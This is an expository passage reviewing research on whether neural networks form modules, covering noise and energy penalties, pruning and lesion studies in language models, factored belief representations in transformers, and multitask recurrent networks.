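When α is 0, the sum no longer depends on activity and becomes σ² Σᵢⱼ *Wᵢⱼ*², an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty does not discourage mixing. In the earlier two-cue example, one network stored *x* and *y* (each +1 or −1) in separate units, and another stored (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. To recover the cues, each unit needs one outgoing weight of 1 in the first network and two outgoing weights of size 1/√2 in the second. The squared weights add up to 2 in both networks, so constant noise causes the same error in each.

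Noise that grows with activity can make a difference if activity cannot be negative. Each unit then needs a constant baseline to keep its activity at or above zero. The table compares the two networks when each unit stores its signal plus the smallest such baseline.

| Noise and activity | Error with separate units (in σ²) | Error with mixed units (in σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 2 | 2 |
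| α = 2, activity can be negative | 2 | 2 |
| α = 2, activity cannot be negative | 4 | 6 |
| α = 2, activity cannot be negative, only one cue per episode | 3 | 2 |

In the third row, each separate unit has an activity of 0 or 2, and its squared activity averages 2. Each mixed unit has an activity of 0, 1.41 or 2.83, and its squared activity averages 3. The mixed units reach higher activity because both cues sometimes push them in the same direction, and this higher activity makes them noisier.

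The example depends on having only two units. With four, a network could use one unit for each signal's positive values and another for its negative values. It would then need no baselines, and the separate and mixed arrangements would tie again. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether noise produces modules in a larger network.

The main experiment used networks with four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. Networks trained without noise or with constant noise mixed the inputs together. Those trained with α at 1 or 2 formed four modules, one for each function. The weighted-activity penalty produced the same division without noise. A linear network with α at 2 did not form modules, which is consistent with the second row of the table.

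The networks could also form a division that was not present in their inputs. In one version of the task, they had to combine two of the inputs before applying the functions. The first layer then formed three modules, with the two inputs sharing one, and later layers formed four. When the networks instead had to combine two of the functions' results, they kept four separate modules until the last layer.

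Dropout noise also grows with the square of activity, because switching off a unit of activity *h* with probability *p* causes an average squared disturbance of *ph*². Dropout produced modular connections in the same study too. A designer who uses dropout to prevent overfitting may therefore encourage modules unintentionally.

These pressures favor modular solutions but do not necessarily make them easy to find. In small networks, stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors. The number of training examples needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output does not depend on a particular input, a network needs examples close enough together to show the effect of each input. If this takes ten examples along each dimension, four dimensions require about 10,000 examples and eight require about 100 million.

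The designers built in the noise or the penalty, and also a task made of separate functions. They trained the networks on correct answers, so the experiments did not test agents that pursue goals through actions. The inputs contained everything needed to produce the outputs. Noise in the networks' own units favoured modules because it made some ways of carrying the same information less reliable.

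### When an energy cost separates variables and when it mixes them

Neurons use energy when they fire, and a simple penalty for this is the sum of the squared activities of all units. In the two-cue example, each unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1, so this energy penalty equals the weighted-activity penalty with α at 2. The last two rows of the table therefore also show the effect of the energy penalty. It favours separate units when both cues occur in every episode and mixed units when only one does.

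A unit's average squared activity is the variance of its signal plus the square of its baseline. The total variance is the same for both arrangements, so the difference in activity comes from the baselines. Each unit's baseline depends on the lowest value its signal takes. If both cues can be −1 together, (*x* + *y*)/√2 can fall to −1.41, so the mixed unit needs a higher baseline than the separate units, which need only 1. If only one cue occurs in each episode and the other counts as 0, the mixed signal never falls below −0.71, so the mixed unit needs a lower baseline than the separate units.

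Correlation between the cues does not affect this comparison as long as all four combinations sometimes occur and each cue points left as often as right. Even if the cues agreed in 99% of episodes, the totals would still be 4 for separate units and 6 for mixed ones. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this effect and conclude that variables separate when their combinations of values are spread widely enough, even if the variables are not independent.

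In the experiment with four functions, an energy cost on activity alone produced modules but left some units permanently inactive. The weighted-activity penalty avoided this because it barely penalises a unit whose outgoing weights are near zero, so training can reactivate the unit if it becomes useful.

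## Whether modules appear in ordinary training, in processing and in memory

Most neural networks train without a connection penalty or a schedule of changing goals. In the experiment on noise, baseline networks trained this way mixed their four inputs together, although the task consisted of four independent functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* attributes this to the many solutions in which a network mixes its inputs arbitrarily in the early layers and undoes the mixing later. These solutions vastly outnumber those that keep four separate channels, and training for accuracy alone does not favor the separate channels.

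That network was small and trained on an artificial task. Researchers have also looked for modules in networks trained on images, text and memory tasks. Their findings depend on whether they examined wiring, the effects of damage, or directions of activity.

### Clusters in the wiring

In their first study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units each. After an initial period, they gradually removed 90% of the connections, starting with the weakest, while training continued. They then divided the units into four groups and calculated the normalised cut, which is 0 if the groups are disconnected and about 3 if the connections are unrelated to the groups. They compared each network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled.

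The table gives averages over ten networks per condition. A "clear case" is a network with a lower normalised cut than all of its shuffled versions.

| Training data | No dropout: trained | Shuffled | Clear cases | Dropout: trained | Shuffled | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Items of clothing | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 |
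| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 60,000 random images, random labels | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 0 |
| 3,000 random images, random labels | 1.88 | 2.01 | 10 | 2.04 | 2.06 | 3 |

Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45. The score divided by four is the average share of a group's total degree that comes from links to other groups. This share was about 60% in untrained networks and between 43% and 52% in the pruned networks trained on real images. The trained networks were therefore more clustered than chance, but roughly half of each group's connection weight still went to other groups. Without dropout, five of the ten networks trained on photographs were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

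Dropout made clustering much clearer, and it also produced modular connections in the later experiments on noise. One might expect dropout to reduce clustering, because a unit that cannot rely on any particular input should spread its connections widely.

Networks trained on random labels became clustered only when they learned the labels. No network could learn 60,000 random labels, and those networks ended up no more clustered than their shuffled versions, so the training algorithm does not produce clusters automatically. Networks without dropout did memorise 3,000 random labels, and all ten became clearly clustered, with the same average score (1.88) as networks that had learned to recognise clothing. Random labels contain no subtasks, so this clustering cannot reflect a division of the task into natural parts.

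Pruning also affected clustering, since the memorising networks were no more clustered than untrained ones before it began. Filan and colleagues chose to prune partly because pressure to reduce connections might cause modularity in biology, so these networks were under some added pressure. Their 2021 paper, which replaced this study, also concluded that trained networks are usually more clustered than untrained ones and often more so than shuffled ones.

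### Subtasks in separate weights

Learned masks gave clearer evidence that parts of a network do separate jobs. Using these masks, Csordás and colleagues found that networks across several standard architectures and datasets generally failed to reuse a part where reuse would have made sense. Their recurrent network, for example, learned addition twice in separate weights.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subroutines, the simpler steps that a network might combine to solve a larger task. They used pruning to find a subnetwork that could carry out one subroutine, then removed it from the full network. In many of the vision and language models they tested, the removal impaired that subroutine but left another intact. This is evidence for functional modules made of weights, though not necessarily for separate groups of units.

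These findings are consistent if training often gives different jobs different weights but does not favor sharing weights between jobs that need the same operation. A programmer who needed to add two pairs of numbers would write one addition function and use it for both. A network that receives the pairs through different inputs would have to learn to route them to the same weights, and sharing those weights would not make it more accurate.

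### Language and reasoning in language models

Language models are a harder test because they learn a very wide range of tasks from one objective, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studies six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It uses 46 tasks from four domains that involve different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

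For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Let *aᵢ* be a unit's activity on the original problem, *aᵢ*′ its activity on the altered one, and *m* the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. They estimated the unit's importance as

(*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*′) × ∂*m*/∂*aᵢ*

This approximates how much the model's preference between the answers would change if the unit behaved as it does on the altered problem. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of units for each task and compared the sets. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

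They then set the activity of the units most important for one task to what it would be on the altered problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

| Domain of the units changed | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
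| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Damaging the language units caused errors in grammar and word form but mostly spared the reasoning, while damaging the physical-reasoning units led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, and it appeared in models that nobody had divided into these domains. The results were similar whether the units' activity was replaced with zero or with its average.

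The effect is less uniform than the average over all pairs suggests. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9% to about 19%. The social units, with a loss of 7.9%, are only weak evidence for a social module.

The domains also share more than the contrast suggests. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the units, would overlap by about 0.1% at most, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is at least 30 times what is expected by chance. The method would also miss some shared parts, because it gives a unit zero importance if its activity is the same on both versions of a problem, even if the model could not answer either version without it. A circuit that processes the question in the same way each time could therefore serve all four domains without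 appearing in any of the sets.

Han and colleagues used GPT-2, a much older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, as a baseline. Its important units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the domains differ in more than vocabulary, since GPT-2 can represent words about objects and feelings. However, GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability. Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training would test more directly whether the division appears as the model learns to reason.

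### Whether the division follows the job or the wording

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) separated vocabulary from ability more carefully, using five smaller models. In some tasks the models had to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, and in others they had to spell out the same expression in words. In a third version, they had to do the calculation with the numbers already written as words.

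They looked for circuits, which here are sets of connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a problem but replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit with those from an altered problem. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the altered one, the circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* with the circuit − *m* on the altered problem) / (*m* on the original problem − *m* on the altered problem)

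A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference, and 0 means it preserves none. Kisako and colleagues could then test how well the circuit for one task performed another.

The circuits for calculating were similar whether the input used numerals or number words, but they differed from the circuits for spelling out the same expression. The task therefore affected the circuit more than the form of the input did. Circuits for arithmetic also transferred poorly to linguistic tasks such as grammatical agreement, and vice versa.

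Kisako and colleagues included two parsing tasks that both depend on nested structure, which gave shared processing a good chance to appear. One asked which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and the other asked for the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Neither circuit could do the other's task. More surprisingly, the circuit for calculation could not fully do the arithmetic parsing task, even though parsing seems like a step in calculation. The models may calculate in some other way, perhaps by combining memorised answers and rough rules. A search for modules can fail because the network does not divide the work into the subtasks the researcher listed.

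The results also show that counting shared connections is not enough to tell whether circuits are independent, because some circuits with few connections in common could still do each other's tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the circuit for spelling out expressions did reasonably well at calculating them. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit size at the top 2.5% of connections brought in some that spelling did not need. But they also allow that a few heavily used connections may serve many tasks, in which case low overlap doesn't imply independent mechanisms.

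### Comparisons that make a lesion informative

Earlier claims about language modules relied on weaker tests. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units that responded more to language than to control material. Removing these units made the models worse at language tasks. Their attempts to find similar networks for reasoning had mixed results.

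Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raised three objections to this line of work in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* First, setting a unit's activity to zero can cause damage unrelated to the unit's function. Second, selecting units by differences in activity tends to pick out a few outliers with extremely high activity, and removing these might harm almost any ability. Third, a drop in language performance shows a language module only if other abilities survive. Han and colleagues answer the third objection by comparing across domains, and partly answer the first by using several kinds of replacement.

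In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Different kinds of agreement used the same units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a similar overlap between reasoning about other people's beliefs and working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 20 models, removing units selected for the first ability generally impaired the second more than removing the least active units did. This is a weak baseline, though, because nearly inactive units usually contribute little.

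Both findings concern reuse, which Csordás and colleagues' networks lacked. The tasks may explain the difference. A language model receives every problem through the same input and answers through the same output, so a single part can serve several tasks without extra routing.

The choice of measure can still change which module a researcher finds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports tests of 17 models for units specialised for Chinese or English. Removing the Chinese units always hurt Chinese more than English, but removing the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. A different way of selecting units reversed this asymmetry. But when the study combined the two removals into one test, the damage was greater for the targeted language in all 17 models. Some separation between the languages therefore seems robust, but the claim that only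 Chinese has its own units depends on how the units are selected.

### A workspace that many processes share

Separate processes must exchange results to solve a problem together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a common format that might allow this. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in isolation, and that information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace.

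They began by looking for internal activity that a model could readily put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. They then combined the average with the model's output weights to get one direction of activity for each token in its vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, whether or not it is about to mention them.

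Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. It contains the patterns of activity that are sums of a few of these directions with positive weights. In one example, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and also to introspect. As it counted, its J-space contained words for being halfway and being done that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

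When the J-space was suppressed, models could still parse text, write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is a single dissociation, and complex reasoning might be the first thing to fail under many kinds of disturbance. Han and colleagues found roughly the converse when they damaged language units, which harmed grammar but spared reasoning. But the two studies used different models and interventions, so together they do not establish a double dissociation.

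Gurnee and colleagues also tested the workspace account by training a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour then improved in conversations without any interruption, although the training had not targeted that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that what the model is disposed to say also influences what it does.

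The J-space does not fit the usual definitions of a module well. It is a set of directions, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, rather than a group of units. It is not a subspace either, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the model's activity has dimensions, so the directions may together span the whole space. The J-space is distinctive because only a few of its directions are strongly active at once, mainly in the middle layers, and because they interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do. A workspace also differs from a module in making information widely available instead of processing it in isolation. The finding does not imply that the processes using the workspace are modules. Gurnee and colleagues point out that language models have no obviously separable input processors like those in the theory of the brain.

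### Predicting text and pursuing goals

Han and colleagues argue from their results that specialisation does not require an energy cost, because nothing in a language model's objective penalises active units. A popular explanation for specialised brain regions has been that brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Han and colleagues suggest that interference is the cause instead. If several kinds of reasoning operate on the same text, mixed representations could corrupt one another, and learning in one domain could overwrite what was learned in another.

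The first part of this argument is convincing for the kind of specialisation Han and colleagues measured. Their experiments did not test the second part, which would require varying the amount of interference and seeing whether the division changed. In the small network with four independent functions, ordinary training produced no modules even though the functions could have interfered. The studies differ in that the small network had only one task, and Han and colleagues looked for the most important units for each domain rather than for groups with separate wiring.

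Next-token training also differs from training for goals because the network's predictions don't affect the text it trains on. An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so it can avoid situations that would require an ability it lacks. A predictor of varied text cannot avoid arithmetic or grammar in this way.

Han and colleagues studied models that had been further trained to follow instructions, which is closer to training for goals. But they cite earlier work in which such training left circuits largely unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training changed what the J-space contained, adding reactions from the point of view of the assistant the model plays. Neither result suggests that training for goals created the division.

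### When a memory can divide

Whether memory divides into modules depends partly on the world it describes. Suppose two hidden variables, *x* and *y*, each have ten possible values, from 0 to 9. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the 100 combinations. The probabilities must add up to 1, so 99 numbers determine them all. If the variables are independent, separate beliefs about *x* and *y* are enough, and each needs nine numbers, for a total of 18.

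The saving lasts as long as new observations keep the beliefs independent. Let the current belief be *b*₁(*x*)*b*₂(*y*), and suppose the probability of an observation is a product *f*(*x*)*g*(*y*). The updated belief is proportional to

[*f*(*x*)*b*₁(*x*)] × [*g*(*y*)*b*₂(*y*)]

This is again one factor for each variable, so the agent can update the two beliefs separately.

Now suppose the agent learns only that *x* + *y* = 9. Each variable is still equally likely to have any of its ten values, so the agent's separate beliefs about *x* and *y* do not change. But only ten of the 100 combinations remain possible. If the agent later sees that *x* is 3, it should be certain that *y* is 6. An agent with only the two separate beliefs would still give 6 a probability of one in ten.

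In this simple case, the agent could store the sum as an extra item instead of keeping 99 numbers. With many noisy observations of the sum, such a short summary may not exist. If nothing later reveals either variable or makes a choice depend on their combination, the agent loses nothing by forgetting the connection.

### Separate beliefs in transformers

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks take advantage of such savings. They combined five independent hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step, each process produced a symbol, and one of 432 possible tokens represented the combination of all five symbols. The transformer received only these tokens, with no indication that each had five components.

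A joint belief about the five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas the joint beliefs would have required 135. The result was similar in a network four times as wide, which had plenty of room for the joint belief. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions for each process added up to 14, compared with 12 for all of them together, so the subspaces overlapped little. In untrained networks, they overlapped heavily.

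They then made separate beliefs inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A token that looks surprising for one process is more likely to be a random replacement, so it should also count for less as evidence about the others. If *w* is the probability that the token was genuine, the new belief is

*w* × (product of updated beliefs) + (1 − *w*) × (product of beliefs without the update)

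A mixture of two products is generally not a product, so the processes become coupled, as they do when an agent sees a sum. At every noise level, the networks' activity still first shrank to about ten dimensions. It stayed near ten with 20% random tokens, but with more noise it slowly gained dimensions and the predictions improved. The networks thus started with a division that the data did not fully support, and lost it only when it reduced accuracy enough.

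This is strong evidence that separate representations are easy for a transformer to learn, but part of the reason may be how it produces its output. In a transformer's final step, adding scores multiplies probabilities. The network can therefore predict independent symbols by adding one set of scores for each process, which already favours separate directions. In these processes, each belief about a process also corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next symbol, so the experiment cannot distinguish divided beliefs from divided predictions. The earlier fractal had the same problem. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, but it was less clear in wider ones.

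### Beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the theory to simulated agents that respond to one another. It may seem that interaction should couple beliefs about them, but it does not if the observer sees every action. Once the observer knows what each agent received and did, the evidence about one agent's hidden state says nothing more about another's. (The agents must also start out independent.)

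In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. Each agent had nine possible combinations of hidden state and latest action. For *N* agents, a joint belief requires 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and separate beliefs require 8*N*, or 59,048 and 40 for five agents. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in a transformer's activity was within one of the number for ideal separate beliefs. Ideal joint beliefs needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

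Ehrlich and colleagues also changed the beliefs directly. In a transformer that predicted two interacting agents, they replaced the activity in one agent's subspace with the activity that would follow a different history. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict after the same change. They could do this for either agent separately, so the subspaces had distinct effects. The method did not work well for every process they tried, but a successful intervention is better evidence of separate memories than a successful probe.

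The saving shrank when the observer could not see one agent's actions. In another set of processes, ideal beliefs needed 8 dimensions if all actions were visible and about 22 if either agent's were hidden. To account for 95% of the variation, transformers needed 16 dimensions on average with all actions visible and 27 with one agent's hidden. They needed more dimensions with hidden actions in all ten comparisons, though the ranges overlapped. As with the sum of two variables, memory had to be more complicated when observations were less informative.

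One theorem in the paper shows that any process producing two streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other. The existence of such a description therefore doesn't show that its parts correspond to anything in the world. The description saves dimensions only if the parts are small. A process may also have several such descriptions, and which one a transformer tends to learn is an open question.

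### Recurrent networks with many tasks

An agent could divide its memory by holding separate beliefs about separate variables or, if it has many tasks, by giving each task its own store. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. Several tasks required the network to remember a stimulus through a delay before responding. An additional input indicated which task to perform.

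Many units formed clusters that were active in particular groups of tasks and specialised in different cognitive processes. The networks also combined what they had learned, performing one task when given a suitable combination of the instructions for other tasks. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, using a method that protects earlier learning, their units took part in a wider mixture of tasks. The order of training can therefore affect how clearly units divide into clusters, even if the final set of tasks is the same.

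Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined how recurrent networks perform multiple tasks. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how activity changes over time that carries out a particular operation. One example is a ring attractor, a circle of stable states that can hold any angle. Tasks that required the same operation, remembering a direction, shared one ring instead of each having a separate memory store.

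These motifs belonged to identifiable clusters of units when the networks' activity could only be positive, and damaging a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. This dependence on positive activity fits the calculations on noise and energy, in which separate units had an advantage only when activity could not be negative. It also shows that a network can reuse a computation without dedicating a group of units to it.

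An agent that must remember a direction in ten different tasks has less to learn if the tasks share one ring than if each task has its own store. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks could learn new tasks quickly by rearranging existing motifs. But a test based on finding one module per task would count the shared ring as a failure to form separate modules.

### How much of the evidence concerns agents

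The studies differ in what they mean by a part and in what they compare it with.

| Study | What the network learned to do | What was separate | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* | Classify images | Groups of units, by wiring | Shuffled weights and random labels |
| Csordás and colleagues | Give correct answers | Weights | Inverted masks |
| Han and colleagues | Predict text, then follow instructions | Units, by lesion | Other domains and GPT-2 |
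| Kisako and colleagues | Predict text | Connections, by transfer between tasks | Circuits for other tasks |
| Shai and colleagues | Predict symbols | Subspaces | Size of the joint belief |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Predict interacting agents | Subspaces, by intervention | Predictions without the intervention |
| Driscoll and colleagues | Give correct responses after delays | Operations, sometimes clusters of units | Activity that could be negative |

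None of these networks learned only from a reward for reaching goals. The recurrent networks of Yang and Driscoll behaved most like goal-directed agents, because they had to remember something and then respond, but they learned from examples of the correct response. Soligo and colleagues' agents learned from reward, but their training also penalised connections. Most of the evidence that ordinary training divides a memory comes from networks trained to predict, and it supports division into separate subspaces better than division into separate groups of units.

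Agents may not divide their memories in the same way. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, every token depended on all five processes, so an error in any of the five beliefs immediately made the predictions worse. An agent's reward may not depend on all of its beliefs, and Kuo and colleagues' agents earned nearly ideal rewards with cluttered memories. Agents may also behave well when their beliefs are tangled together.

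Acting can also change which beliefs become coupled. An agent knows its own actions, so influencing two independent hidden variables need not connect its beliefs about them. But other agents' actions, which it often cannot see, can connect those beliefs, and so can a single reward that depends on both variables, much as observing their sum would. Suppose an agent in the corridor with two junctions learns at the end only how many of its two turns were correct. If one was correct, the agent knows that it found exactly one of the two rewards, but not which one. If the rewards stay in the same places for the next episode, the best memory has to keep that connection, so two separate beliefs about the junctions are no longer enough.
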